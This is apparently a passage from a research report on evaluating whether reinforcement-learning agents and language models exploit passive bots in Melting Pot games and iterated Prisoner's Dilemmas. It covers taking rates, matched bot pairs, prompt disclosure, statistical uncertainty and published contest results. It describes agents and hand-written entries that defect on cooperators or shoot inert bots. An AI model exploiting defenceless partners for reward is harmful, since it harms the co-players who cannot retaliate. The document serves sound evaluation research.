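A learning agent may also fail to find the policy with the highest reward. In *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games*, one version of a reward-maximising learner explored too little to learn to cooperate with a stricter form of tit-for-tat, even when it looked nine moves ahead. It always defected, although cooperating would have earned it more reward.

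### Who gains and who loses

Outside the Prisoner's Dilemma, an evaluator also has to ask what would have happened to the bot if the agent had acted differently. In *profitable taking*, the agent gains and a cooperating partner loses. *Harmless taking* means that the agent uses something its partner would have left unused, so it should not count towards the taking rate. Neither is the same as unprofitable harm, such as flailing in Boat Race. The main cases in Melting Pot look like this:

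| What the agent does | Agent's reward | Bot's reward | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma: defects on a cooperator instead of cooperating | +2 | −3 | Profitable taking |
| Coins: picks up a coin that its partner would otherwise have collected | +1 | −3 | Profitable taking |
| Gift Refinements: keeps all three tokens from a gift instead of returning one | +1 | −3 | Profitable taking |
| Clean Up: eats instead of cleaning beside four altruists | Rises | Hardly changes | Harmless taking |
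| Territory: paints walls that an inert bot ignores | Rises | No change | Harmless taking |
| Territory: shoots a bot that it knows to be inert | No change, or a small loss | No change | None of the three |
| Boat Race: flails beside a paddler | Falls | Falls | Unprofitable harm |
| Commons Harvest: shoots a pacifist near a patch of apples | Usually rises | Falls | Mixed |

In Coins, when the agent takes a coin of the bot's colour, the rules deduct 2 points from the bot. If the bot would have reached that coin itself, it also misses the 1 point it would have earned, so it loses 3 in total. Suppose 50 coins of each colour appear. If both players keep to their own colour, each can earn 50. If the agent also takes half of the bot's coins, the agent earns 75, which is 25 more, and the bot ends up with −25, which is 75 less.

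Taking is much less attractive when the partner retaliates. The harsh reciprocator in Coins responds to a single theft by collecting coins of both colours for the next 100 steps. If it takes even one of the agent's coins in that time, the agent loses more than it gained from the theft.

In Gift Refinements, the size of the bot's loss depends on the comparison. If the agent consumes all three tokens from a gift, the bot gets 1 less than if it had kept its raw token, although the players' combined reward rises from 1 to 3. If the agent instead returns one of the three tokens, that token becomes three, so the agent has two and the bot has three. Compared with returning one token, keeping everything gives the agent 1 more and the bot 3 less. This second comparison is better for judging the agent, because the bot gives its token away whatever the agent does.

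A selfish agent would sometimes give tokens to the most generous bots, because they pass on the gifts they receive. If the agent gives one of these bots a raw token, the bot receives three, and if it gives all three back, the agent receives nine. Ordinary givers consume the gifts they receive, so the agent gains nothing by giving to them. Giving to a bot that passes gifts on is therefore not evidence of kindness.

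In Clean Up, the agent wouldn't help the altruists much by cleaning. Agapiou and colleagues say that apples grow at the best rate when two players clean at once, and four altruists who spend much of their time cleaning can probably manage this without the agent's help. A considerate agent would therefore eat apples just as a selfish one would, so an evaluator can't use this scenario to tell them apart.

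In Boat Race, an agent that flails slows the boat down and risks not crossing in time. If it hasn't crossed when the 225-step race ends, it is out for the rest of the episode. The paddler faces the same risk and also incurs the penalty for paddling alone.

A cautious agent might still flail for the first few strokes, because paddling beside a flailer would expose it to the same penalty. But the two rowing styles look different, so the agent can see which one its partner is using, and it has eight races to do so. Self-protection can't explain why an agent would still flail in the last race beside a bot that has paddled all along.

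### Is an inert bot worth removing?

On the open map of Territory, one inert bot joins eight focal agents. Agapiou and colleagues suggest that the agents may capture more territory by removing the bot, since they "need only split it among eight instead of nine". An even split among eight would give each agent an eighth more than one among nine. But the inert bot never paints a wall, so the agents can divide the whole map among eight whether or not they shoot it.

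Once the paint on a wall has dried, the wall gives its owner 1 reward with a probability of 0.01 at each step. According to *Territory*, the documentation for an independent port of the game, a removed player's walls become free to claim again. Removing an active player who held ten walls would therefore make about 0.1 reward per step available to whoever repainted them. An inert bot holds no walls, so removing it frees nothing unless its body is blocking the way to one. Two stray shots at the same wall would also destroy it permanently.

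The remaining reason to shoot a bot is that it might become active later, and a rough calculation shows that even a small chance of this can justify shooting. Suppose the agent will eventually hold 50 walls, and shooting one bot delays all the agent's painting by 5 steps. The agent then loses 5 × 50 × 0.01 = 2.5 in reward. Suppose also that the bot, if it became active, would take ten of those walls for 500 steps, so the agent would lose 50. On these invented but fairly modest figures, the agent should shoot if it thinks the bot has more than a 5% chance of becoming active. An even smaller chance could be enough, because the bot might also shoot the agent, and the agent would then lose everything.

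It is hard to learn much from the timing of the shots, because even a late shot could still be self-interested. The longer the bot does nothing, the less likely it seems to be dangerous, and the less reason the agent has to shoot it. But once the agent has painted every wall it can, it gives up almost nothing by shooting, so even a tiny remaining doubt about the bot would justify the shot.

The scenario is therefore a poor test of whether an agent harms defenceless players for no reason. The bot earns nothing whether or not the agent shoots it, so the attack wouldn't change the background return. A better test would heavily penalise each shot and let the agent learn in training that certain players can never move. If the agent still shot those players, self-interest would no longer explain it.

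### Pacifists and the apples

The pacifists in Commons Harvest never fire, but they can do lasting damage to the apples. An eaten apple has a 2.5% chance per step of growing back if at least three apples remain within a distance of 2, so the average wait is 40 steps. The chance falls to 0.5% with two apples nearby (an average of 200 steps) and 0.1% with one (1,000 steps). With none nearby, the apple never grows back.

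In a patch of four apples close enough together to help one another regrow, an agent that eats one and waits for it to return before eating again gets about 25 apples in 1,000 steps. A pacifist bot that strips the patch gets four, and neither player gets any more from it. If the agent can keep the bot away by shooting it, the agent saves far more apples than the bot loses on that patch, so the players' combined reward rises even though one has attacked the other.

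However, self-interest doesn't always favour shooting. If several focal agents share the patch, they all benefit when one chases the pacifist off, but only that one loses time, so each would prefer another to do it. If none does, a selfish agent has good reason to eat the last apple before the pacifist gets to it. An agent that leaves the pacifist alone could therefore be behaving more selfishly than one that shoots at it.

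Where the agent fires is more informative than how often it fires. Shooting a pacifist that is approaching a healthy patch could well gain the agent more reward than it loses by firing. If the pacifist is far from any apples, the shot protects little, although it might still be a precaution against the pacifist's next move. An agent might also shoot a pacifist standing among plenty of apples to have them to itself. This increases the agent's reward, but it is more like robbing the pacifist than conserving the apples.

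### When the sums are too hard

For most of these games, nobody can calculate the selfish optimum exactly. Too much depends on distances, timing and what the other players do. Agapiou and colleagues therefore estimate it by training special agents that they call exploiters. Each exploiter practises directly on one test scenario for a billion steps, and its own reward is the only thing it learns to increase. The designers also run an agent that acts at random. They then usually place the agent under test on a scale between the two:

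score = (agent's return − random agent's return) / (exploiter's return − random agent's return)

An exploiter has trained with the same bots it will face, so when those bots cooperate unconditionally, it corresponds to an agent whose p is close to 1. An ordinary focal agent that earns less than the exploiter may be showing restraint, but it may also be less skilled or not know how the bots behave.

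Exploiters also fail sometimes. In four of the Collaborative Cooking kitchens, the exploiter paired with an inert partner did no better than the random agent. A selfish agent could have earned more by cooking alone, so the exploiter's score in those kitchens is not an upper bound on what selfish play can earn. The designers list similar failures in several other games, but none in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Coins or Gift Refinements. In Coins the problem is at the low end of the scale, because the random agent did so badly that every other agent looked good by comparison.

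The score also leaves out how the agent earned its reward. An evaluator could record each exploiter's return, its taking rate, and the bots' return. The evaluator could then roughly estimate, without solving the game, how much a well-informed selfish agent takes and how much the bots lose as a result.

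## Comparing the treatment of passive and responsive partners

An agent that often takes from passive bots may simply take from everyone. To find out, an evaluator has to run the same agent against partners who respond, and the result depends heavily on how well the two kinds of partner match. The procedure has five steps:

1. Pair each passive bot with a responsive partner that differs from it in as little else as possible.
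2. Decide whether to tell the agent which kind of partner it has.
3. Define what counts as an opportunity to take, before looking at any results.
4. Record every opportunity and every taking, and the returns of both sides.
5. Divide takings by opportunities for each kind of partner, and compare the two rates.

Passive and responsive partners are easiest to match in a plain Prisoner's Dilemma without a map. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Das, Dube and a colleague, 2026) tested one language model in 30-round games against five fixed opponents, with 50 games against each. The opponents included an unconditional cooperator, a one-strike grim reciprocator and a tit-for-tat player. The prompt gave the payoffs and the last ten rounds, but not the name of the game or the opponent's type. These three opponents all start by cooperating and keep cooperating with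 a partner who cooperates, so they differ only in how they respond to a defection. On a grid, bots also move around and use up resources, so they are harder to match closely.

### Melting Pot's ready-made pairs

Several Melting Pot scenarios are similar enough to serve as pairs, whether or not the designers meant them to:

| Game | Passive bots | Responsive bots | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | One cooperator | One reciprocator, in four versions | Close |
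| Prisoner's Dilemma, two players | One cooperator | One grim reciprocator or tit-for-tat bot | Close |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, eight players | Seven cooperators | Seven grim reciprocators | Close until somebody defects |
| Chicken, eight players | Seven doves | Seven grim reciprocators | Close until somebody plays hawk |
| Commons Harvest, open map | Two pacifists | Two bots that shoot | Poor |
| Territory: Inside Out | Four inert bots | Four bots that sometimes defend themselves | Poor |

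The Coins pair is probably the most useful. Until the agent provokes them, the cooperator and the reciprocators all collect only their own colour. The reciprocators also forgive, so the agent gets new chances to take from them later in the episode.

The four reciprocators differ in when and how they punish. According to Agapiou and colleagues, the generous ones retaliate only when the agent has taken three of their coins within 150 steps. An agent that takes two coins and then waits can repeat this without ever being punished, so for that agent a generous reciprocator is effectively passive. The harsh ones retaliate after a single coin. One generous and one harsh version also begin their punishment with a period of spite, in which they pursue the agent's coins to their own detriment. The harsh reciprocator without this spiteful period is therefore the best match for the cooperator.

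The evaluator should still check that both bots collect coins equally fast when unprovoked. A slower bot leaves more of its coins uncollected, and an agent might take more of them for that reason alone.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two-player comparison is cleaner than the eight-player one. Among seven grim reciprocators, a single lapse by one bot can start a chain of retaliation in which the focal agent had no part. The supply of resources also differs, because seven cooperators keep green resources scarce, while provoked reciprocators switch to red. An agent that collects red among cooperators only because green is scarce would then appear to exploit partners that cannot defend themselves.

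The Chicken pair is better than the Prisoner's Dilemma at showing whether an agent adjusts to its partner. Once a partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma has retaliated, defecting is the agent's best reply, so a calculating agent and one that defects out of habit behave alike. In Chicken, the best reply to a partner who has turned hawk is to play dove, which earns 2 instead of 0. An agent that plays hawk against the doves but yields to provoked reciprocators is adjusting to its partners, while one that keeps playing hawk against both is probably not. However, playing hawk against a dove raises the agent's payoff by 2 and lowers the dove's by only 1, so this is a fairly mild form of exploitation.

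The other two pairs are much weaker comparisons. In Commons Harvest, the bots that shoot do so without being provoked, so an agent that fires at them may be defending itself from the start. In Territory: Inside Out, the bots that sometimes defend themselves also paint walls, which gives the agent a reason to shoot them that it doesn't have with inert bots.

Gift Refinements, Externality Mushrooms and Boat Race have no responsive bots, only bots that always cooperate and bots that never do. Comparing those two groups would test whether an agent can tell helpful partners from unhelpful ones, not whether it treats passive and responsive partners differently. For Gift Refinements, an evaluator would need to build a giver that stops giving to a partner who keeps everything. Clean Up has reciprocators, but the scenario in which they outnumber the focal agents has five reciprocators and two focal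 agents, while the altruists' scenario has four bots and three focal agents.

### Whether to tell the agent

Melting Pot's agents receive no information about their partners beyond what they can observe. An evaluator could mark the harmless bots with a special colour during training, but the agent would then learn from its rewards how to treat marked bots, and the test would mostly measure that training. With a language model, the evaluator can add a sentence to the prompt saying that the partner is harmless, and run the test with and without that sentence.

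If the evaluator doesn't tell the agent its partner's type, the taking rate depends both on whether the agent works out the type and on what it then does. A low rate could therefore just mean that the agent hadn't noticed it was safe to take. Das and colleagues tried to separate these two factors. They cut off the model's written reasoning after each sentence, asked it two multiple-choice questions, one about the opponent's type and one about the next move, and recorded the probability of each answer. In round 14 of one game against the unconditional cooperator, the probability of the correct type settled about halfway through the reasoning, and the probability of defecting rose sharply within about five more sentences.

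Disclosure removes that problem but makes defection harder to interpret. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) points out that defecting can be the optimal choice for a player who knows that the other will always cooperate and how many rounds there are. Evaluators also commonly give the model a selfish objective. In *Nicer Than Humans*, for example, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) asked models to get as many points as possible in the long run. A model that is given this objective and told that its partner always cooperates is following its instructions when it defects. It would be sensible to repeat a disclosed test with an objective that doesn't mention maximising points.

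Some conditions fall in between. The prompt in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) includes a name for the opponent and suggests thinking about strategies "like Tit-for-Tat, Always Cooperate, Always Defect". Mentioning unconditional cooperation could raise the agent's estimate of p, the probability that its partner will tolerate exploitation, even though the prompt doesn't identify the partner as an unconditional cooperator. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) gave models a public reputation score for each opponent and a short record of its past behaviour, which is closer to what people usually know about strangers.

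Jung and colleagues also varied whether the agent's choice was anonymous or visible to its future opponents. A passive bot never retaliates, but an agent that expects other players to find out it took from the bot has to consider that they might. The evaluator should therefore keep the agent's choices private with both passive and responsive partners.

The simplest complete design has four conditions, in which the agent plays either a passive or a responsive partner and is either told or not told how that partner will behave. The two descriptions should be as similar as possible in tone and length, such as "Your partner will cooperate in every round" and "Your partner will cooperate until you defect." The first should not call the passive partner gullible, because the agent might react to the insult.

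Other details of the prompt may matter too. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) describes a useful precaution, which is to keep the game at ten rounds with fixed payoffs while varying the persona, the framing of the instructions and the format in which the agent sees past moves. The experimenters run 30 simulations of each variant, and the opponents include an unconditional cooperator and a tit-for-tat player. If an agent treats these two differently under only one wording, the result is better evidence about the prompt than about the agent.

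### What counts as an opportunity

Raw defection counts are misleading because some defections are retaliation. For example, an agent might defect in round 2 of a 50-round game and from then on copy its partner's previous move. It would defect once against an unconditional cooperator but 48 times against a one-strike grim reciprocator, once in round 2 and then in every round from the fourth onwards, in reply to the reciprocator's own defections. The agent followed the same rule with both partners, and 47 of those 48 defections were arguably self-defence.

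The remedy is to count only actions against a partner that was cooperating when the agent last saw it act. Fontana and colleagues use a measure much like this, which they call troublemaking: the number of unprovoked defections divided by the number of times the opponent had cooperated in the previous round.

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 language models against one another and against fixed strategies. One of them, Claude Opus 4.6, defected 28.5% of the time overall but only 7.2% of the time when its opponent had just cooperated, so most of its defections were replies to a defection. The 7.2% figure pools all the opponents, from unconditional cooperators to grim reciprocators, so we can't tell from it whether the model treated those two types differently.

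The evaluator has to settle a few awkward cases in advance:

- **The opening round.** The agent hasn't yet seen its partner do anything. Fontana and colleagues count an opening defection as unprovoked, but their definition of an occasion requires a previous round. Read literally, an agent that defected throughout a 100-round game with an unconditional cooperator would have 100 unprovoked defections on 99 occasions. It is simpler to leave the opening round out of the rate and report it separately.
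- **The last round.** If the agent knows when the game will end, a reciprocator can't punish a defection in the final round any more than a passive bot can. That round doesn't belong in the comparison. Affonso told the models how many rounds there would be, while Das and colleagues did not.
- **A short memory.** Das and colleagues showed their model only the last ten rounds. After a long spell of mutual defection, the agent's own first offence drops out of view, and a grim reciprocator looks like a player who has always defected. The full record shows who started it, but the agent no longer has that record.
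- **Punishment that looks like cooperation.** A Coins reciprocator that is punishing the agent picks up coins of both colours, and about half the coins are its own colour. Its most recent pickup may therefore look cooperative. A safer rule is to require that the bot has taken none of the agent's coins for some time, for instance 100 steps.

On a grid, the evaluator must also decide when the agent had a choice. In Coins, an opportunity might be any time one of the partner's coins comes within a few steps of the agent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it might be any meeting where the agent could have reached green resources beforehand. Players in this game can't see what others are carrying, so the agent can judge a partner only by the resources it saw the partner collect or by the results of earlier meetings.

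It helps to check that a language model understands the game before running these comparisons, because a model that misreads the record could fail to identify a cooperator and defect on it. Fontana and colleagues tested understanding with questions such as what the lowest possible payoff was and what a player had done in round 5. For most kinds of question, 80% to 100% of the answers were correct.

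### Comparing the rates

The figures in this example are invented. An agent takes 640 times from passive bots and 90 times from responsive partners, a sevenfold difference. But the passive bots went on cooperating whatever the agent did, so they gave it 1,000 opportunities. The responsive partners spent much of their time retaliating and gave it only 300. The taking rates are

640 / 1,000 = 0.64 and 90 / 300 = 0.30

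so the agent is a little more than twice as likely to take from a passive bot when it has the chance. The difference between the rates is 0.34.

Rates correct for the number of opportunities, but they can still mislead because retaliation also affects *when* the opportunities occur. Suppose an agent cooperates for nine rounds and then defects for the remaining 41, whoever its partner is. Leaving out the opening round, it takes from an unconditional cooperator on 41 of 49 opportunities, a rate of 0.84. A one-strike grim reciprocator stops cooperating after round 10, so it gives the agent only ten opportunities. The agent takes on the last two, a rate of 0.20. These rates make the agent look highly selective, even though it followed the same schedule with both partners.

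The evaluator can avoid this by calculating separate rates for opportunities up to and including the first time the agent takes from a partner, and for later opportunities. Here the earlier rate is 1 in 9 with each partner and the later rate is 100% with each, so the apparent selectivity disappears.

The rate up to the first taking is also a check on the pairing. Without disclosure, an agent can't tell an unconditional cooperator from a reciprocator until somebody defects, so its rates against the two should be about equal. If they differ by more than chance explains, the bots probably differ in some way the evaluator missed, such as how they move or what they leave lying around. With disclosure, a difference at this stage is one of the most informative results in the test, because the agent is responding to what it knows about its partner before the partner has any reason to retaliate.

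A grim reciprocator provides little evidence after the agent first takes from it. In a two-player game, a one-strike version offers only one more opportunity to observe exploitation, in the round before the agent sees it retaliate. Tit-for-tat players and the harsh reciprocator in Coins return to cooperation if the agent lets them, so the evaluator can see whether the agent takes from them again after being punished.

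### How many independent results there are

The difference of 0.34 is less certain than it looks from 1,300 recorded opportunities, because those opportunities are not independent. The same trained network made many of the choices, and a network that has learned to take from cooperators will do so repeatedly. If each opportunity were an independent trial, the 95% confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, would run from about 0.28 to 0.40.

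The evaluator needs to know whether the difference would reappear if somebody trained the agents again from scratch. Agapiou and colleagues trained each agent type three times in each game. In Coins, each run produced five agents, which gives 15 of each type, but the five in a run learned by playing with one another, so there are only three independent results for a claim about the training method.

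Suppose that the invented agent's three training runs gave differences of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.07. The mean is still 0.34 and the standard deviation is about 0.27. With three results, the 95% interval is

0.34 ± 4.30 × 0.27 / √3

which runs from about −0.32 to 1.00. The multiplier is 4.30, instead of the familiar 1.96, because three results say so little about how much training runs vary. All three runs point the same way, but the data are still compatible with no difference, or even with an agent that takes *less* from passive bots.

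More training runs would narrow the interval, but more episodes with the same three sets of agents would hardly help. If the mean and the spread stayed the same, five runs would give an interval from about 0.01 to 0.67, which just excludes zero, and ten would narrow it to between 0.15 and 0.53.

Evaluators usually can't repeat a language model's training, so any claim has to be about that particular model. The natural unit of analysis is then the whole game, since the rounds within it depend on one another. Das and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling whole games. Affonso's frontier models played against each fixed strategy only once in each game, which Affonso acknowledges limits the precision of the estimates for individual models. That may be enough to find broad differences between models, but not to establish how one of them treats an unconditional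 cooperator compared with a grim reciprocator.

### Why the standard scores don't settle it

An agent's published Melting Pot scores on the two scenarios of a pair can't be compared directly, because the ceiling of the normalised score usually comes from an exploiter, an agent trained on that scenario. An exploiter should learn to defect among cooperators and to cooperate among grim reciprocators. A score of 1 therefore represents opposite behaviour in the two scenarios.

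In the 50-round game, an ideal exploiter earns 250 against an unconditional cooperator and about 150 against a one-strike grim reciprocator. For simplicity, suppose that the random agent at the bottom of the scale earns nothing. The scores of two agents that treat everyone alike are then:

| | Score with the cooperator | Score with the reciprocator |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that always cooperates | 0.60 | 1.00 |
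| Agent that always defects | 1.00 | 0.36 |

Neither agent distinguishes between its partners, yet each scores very differently in the two scenarios. Agapiou and colleagues also give the top score of 1 to whichever agent did best, which isn't always the exploiter. If the exploiter trained badly, an agent's score depends on which other agents they happened to test.

Background return is a more promising measure. In the first edition of Melting Pot, Leibo and colleagues wanted to compare algorithms by focal return, and suggested background return for judging whether an agent is suitable for practical use. They also suggested measuring how unequally rewards are distributed among the bots, which is useful when there are many of them. If an agent defects on one of seven cooperators, its victim loses 3, but the mean falls by only about 0.4. An agent that kept defecting on the same bot would be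 much easier to spot from the individual returns.

A background return also needs a baseline. The evaluator could replace the focal agent with one that always cooperates, run the same scenario, and see how much better the bots do.

Few researchers seem to have taken up the suggestion. Agapiou and colleagues' published learning curves show focal returns. But the organisers of the 2023 contest did look at how the bots fared, and Das and colleagues apply the same idea on a small scale by plotting the opponent's running total next to the model's for a game against the unconditional cooperator.

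Background return can't measure how an agent treats inert bots, because they earn nothing whether or not the agent shoots them. The taking rate can't either, because a bot that never acts never cooperates, and so never provides an opportunity as defined here. The evaluator has to count the shots at inert bots in the game's event log and divide by the number of times the agent had an inert bot within range.

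## Results for reinforcement-learning agents

The published results from Melting Pot and its 2023 contest include focal returns, some background returns and a few remarks about what the agents did, but no taking rate. They are enough to answer some questions about how trained agents treat passive bots, but not to show how much most of the bots lost.

### The 2022 baselines

Agapiou and colleagues tested three algorithms on Melting Pot 2.0. Each trains a neural network by trial and error to choose actions based on the image it receives. ACB (actor-critic baseline) makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than the network had predicted. V-MPO uses the same kind of network with a different training rule. OPRE, the only one designed for multiplayer games, also learns to switch between 16 broad strategies.

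The designers ran each algorithm three times in each game and trained every agent for a billion steps. The agents trained only with other agents from the same run. The designers also trained versions of the agents that shared rewards with one another.

ACB scored highest on average, followed by V-MPO and then OPRE. ACB had come last in the first edition, and the designers think it improved mainly because they added PopArt, which rescales rewards so that one set of training parameters can work in every game. They describe the results, which are now mainly of historical interest, as a rough guide to what off-the-shelf methods could do with little tuning.

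The score for each scenario appears only as a learning curve showing the mean and spread of the three runs. The summary chart averages all of a game's scenarios. In the eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma, that average covers one scenario with seven unconditional cooperators, one with a single cooperator, one with defectors and three with grim reciprocators. An agent's average therefore depends more on how it treats partners who retaliate than on how it treats those who don't.

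The curves show only focal return, so readers cannot work out the bots' losses from them. Suppose an agent earns 150 against an unconditional cooperator in the two-player game. It could have cooperated in 50 meetings, in which case the bot also earned 150, or defected in 30, in which case the bot earned nothing. Agapiou and colleagues report that less trained agents take longer to interact and so have fewer meetings per episode. A rising curve could therefore mean that the agent is learning to defect, or only that it is collecting resources faster.

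The same limitation applies to the doves in Chicken, the givers in Gift Refinements and the cooperators in Externality Mushrooms. The designers don't comment on how the baselines behaved with any of these bots, but they do comment on Coins and Territory: Rooms.

### Coins: taking from everyone

None of the baselines learned to cooperate in Coins. Agapiou and colleagues found this by watching the agents play, because the normalised scores made the agents look cooperative.

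An agent that only breaks even can get a high normalised score. Two players who collect coins of every colour each score about zero. If each picks up 40 coins, half of them the other's colour, each gains 40 points and loses 2 for each of the 20 coins the other took from it. The random agent, which sets the bottom of the scale, does much worse. In an invented example where the random agent earns −200 and the best agent earns 50, an agent that earns 0 gets a normalised score of 0.8.

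The designers say this distortion affects every Coins scenario, which is puzzling for the one with a pure cooperator. A perfect cooperator never takes its partner's coins, so a random agent paired with it should score zero or better. Perhaps the cooperator sometimes walks over the many coins that a random partner leaves, but the designers don't discuss this.

An agent that has never learned to leave its partner's coins alone will presumably take them from both cooperators and reciprocators. Taking them is the best response to the cooperator but a poor one to the harsh reciprocator. A high score with the cooperator therefore doesn't show that the agent recognised that its partner was easy to exploit. Leibo and colleagues point out that agents can be expected to do well with the bots only if they have come across similar behaviour while training with one another. In Coins, the agents' training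 partners also took everything, so the agents had little chance to learn how a cooperative partner behaves.

Measuring theft as a share of the coins an agent collects could even make such an agent look considerate towards cooperators. Suppose 50 coins of each colour appear, and the agent goes for any coin it sees. Beside a cooperator, it gets all 50 of its own coins and perhaps half of the bot's, so a third of the coins it collects belong to its partner. Beside a defector, which also takes some of the agent's coins, the share would be about half, even though the agent behaves the same way. A taking rate would remove most of this effect, because it divides the number of stolen coins by the number of the partner's coins within reach.

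### Territory: failing to take

In Territory: Rooms, a focal agent visiting eight inert bots can paint almost the whole map unopposed. Agapiou and colleagues report that an agent that acted at random did better in this scenario than some of the trained agents, though worse than most. The trained agents that did worse failed to use an opportunity that would have harmed no one, so their low scores are not evidence of consideration for the bots.

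One of the contest entries suggests a likely cause of this result, which the designers don't explain. MeltingTeam, whose methods Trivedi and colleagues describe in the contest report, built on the 2022 baselines and found that the published PopArt settings were too high for this game. With the team's initial setting, the agents got stuck never leaving their own rooms. Agents that train together in Rooms can earn a steady reward by staying at home, and those that do will not find out that their neighbours are inert. This can't be the whole explanation, since an agent that painted its own room competently should still do better than one acting at random, so the worst agents had probably learned something less useful than staying at home.

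The other Territory maps fit this account fairly well. The designers don't list the open map or Inside Out among the exceptions when the neighbours are inert. Players on those maps start away from most of the walls and have to find them, so an agent can't learn to stay where it starts. The random agent did beat some trained agents on Inside Out, but in a scenario where the four neighbours were active and mostly tolerant.

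A similar failure may have occurred in Clean Up, where only the agents trained on shared reward did significantly better than random. MeltingTeam noted that agents unable to clean efficiently get no apples, and so no reward to learn from. A self-interested agent trained under those conditions might not have learned to harvest well, and so might have harvested poorly even when four altruists cleaned the river for it. This is a guess, because the average covers nine scenarios and only one includes the altruists.

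Trained agents can also harm a co-player through incompetence. In Collaborative Cooking, the random agent did better alongside a skilled chef than any trained agent did, because it stayed out of the way while the trained agents interfered with the chef's work. An evaluator who looked only at the chef's results might mistake the interference for hostility.

### Agents trained on shared reward

In training, the shared-reward agents received the average of all players' rewards instead of their own. This reverses the incentive to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With two players, each gets 3 if both cooperate, 2.5 if only one does, and 1 if neither does, so cooperating earns an agent more whatever its partner does. An agent that fully learns this will always cooperate, so it should not exploit unconditional cooperators, without needing to identify them.

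Sharing rewards discourages an agent from exploiting a co-player only when the co-player would lose more than the agent would gain. In Chicken, a hawk and a dove together earn more than two doves, so a shared-reward agent should still play hawk against a dove.

In the first edition, Leibo and colleagues found that agents trained on a shared reward were often less robust than selfish agents when paired with unfamiliar partners. The 2022 results were similar overall, but Agapiou and colleagues reported that shared-reward agents did best in Clean Up, the Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt and two of the Commons Harvest maps. The designers suspect that sharing rewards made learning harder in the other games. When everyone receives the same reward, an agent can't easily tell which of its own actions helped, and it may learn to do nothing while others earn the reward.

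The good average in the Prisoner's Dilemma is roughly what one would expect from agents that cooperate by habit. Using the normalised scores worked out earlier for the 50-round game, constant cooperation averages 0.90 and constant defection 0.52 across one scenario with an unconditional cooperator and three with a grim reciprocator. So the shared-reward agents could have had the best average while earning less than the selfish ones from the seven cooperators. Determining whether they spared those bots would require the background return, which the designers didn't publish.

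The Coins results suggest that shared reward may not be enough to make agents cooperate. With shared reward, each player loses 0.5 when either takes a coin of the other's colour, and gains 0.5 when either takes a coin of their own colour. These agents were therefore rewarded for learning the difference, but the designers reported that none of the agents they tested learned to cooperate, presumably including these. Taking the partner's coins raises a selfish agent's own score in the short run, but a shared-reward agent that does so has failed to learn what it was rewarded for.

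### The 2023 contest

The contest had three stages, and entrants had to submit agents for all four games. Scores were scaled so that 1.0 matched the best 2022 baseline.

| Stage | Scenarios | Teams | Teams above the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22, with the bots' code available | 73 | 8 |
| Practice | 12 hidden scenarios | 23 | 8 |
| Final | 51 hidden scenarios, including those 12 | 23 | 8 |

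During the ten-day practice stage, teams saw their scores on the 12 hidden scenarios and could adjust their agents. For the final, each team chose up to three of its earlier submissions. The organisers ran each one for 80 episodes per scenario and kept the team's best result.

Trivedi and colleagues went further than the designers of the baselines and charted the bots' returns beside those of the focal agents in each game, for the top 12 teams. They don't break the charts down by scenario, so a low return for the bots in the Prisoner's Dilemma could mean that the focal agents exploited cooperators or that they provoked reciprocators into retaliating. The Territory charts don't show how the entries treated inert bots.

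The organisers found that entries with hand-written rules cooperated especially poorly with the bots. They had assumed that agents trained by reinforcement learning would not exploit the difference between focal agents and bots, and had not accounted for people writing rules to do so. In one video from Territory, two focal agents remove the only bot in their area and then share the territory peacefully. Trivedi and colleagues don't say what kind of bot it was.

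The winning entry preferred red resources, but it won through its results in other games rather than by exploiting cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which was one of its weakest games. The organisers used a statistical model to estimate the separate abilities of eight entries, and the winner ranked last of the eight at the Prisoner's Dilemma. Constant defection does badly against reciprocators, and the winner's own agents would also have defected on one another when they met.

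### What the entries were built to do

The contest report describes several entries in enough detail to predict, from the rules and training rewards, how they would probably treat passive bots. Nobody published counts of what the agents did.

| Entry | Prisoner's Dilemma | Territory: Rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Marlshmallows (the winner), hand-written rules | Prefers red resources | Attacks players that don't give the team's signal |
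| monkey_king, hand-written rules | Cooperates until partners have repeatedly defected on it | Late in the game, invades rooms with mostly unpainted walls |
| Tess-v1, reinforcement learning | Rewarded for collecting green and for cooperating | Rewarded for painting walls and for removing players |
| MeltingTeam, reinforcement learning | Rewarded only when both players cooperate | Trained beside idle players, and later rewarded for shooting |

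The winner's hand-written rules would make its agents defect on unconditional cooperators whenever red resources were in view. The hand-written rules for the monkey_king agents would never lead them to defect on such co-players, because these agents turn to red only after suffering several defections.

In Territory, both would attack inert bots, but for different reasons. The winner's agents begin with a fixed sequence of turns and paint shots, and treat any neighbour that doesn't do the same as an outsider. An inert bot fails this check, and so does a well-armed aggressor, because the check tests whether a player belongs to the team, regardless of its ability to fight back.

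The monkey_king rules come much closer to targeting passive agents. For the first 100 steps, the agent stays in its own room and responds only to intrusions. From step 200, if it sees that most of the walls in the room above are unclaimed, it breaks in, attacks whoever is there and paints the walls. An inert bot never paints anything, so its room always meets this condition, while a neighbour that has painted its own walls is safer. However, a person wrote this rule, and the agent did not learn it from experience. That person may also have meant the rule to find empty rooms rather than weak neighbours.

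MeltingTeam's agents would probably cooperate with the seven cooperators too, because they were trained to cooperate with everyone. They received a reward of 3 for mutual cooperation and nothing for any other outcome. The team thought the ideal strategy was to cooperate with its own agents and defect on the bots, but it couldn't find a way to tell the two apart from the images. An evaluator who saw only the agents' behavior would mistake it for restraint, even though the team had wanted them to defect on the bots.

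The team's work on Territory comes closest in the contest to an experiment on how a learner treats defenceless players. In the first stage, one agent trained on a map where all the others stood idle, and it received extra reward for claiming walls. It learned to explore the map, break through walls and claim what it found, "while ignoring the other agents". A self-interested agent would be expected to do this if it had had time to learn that its neighbours never move.

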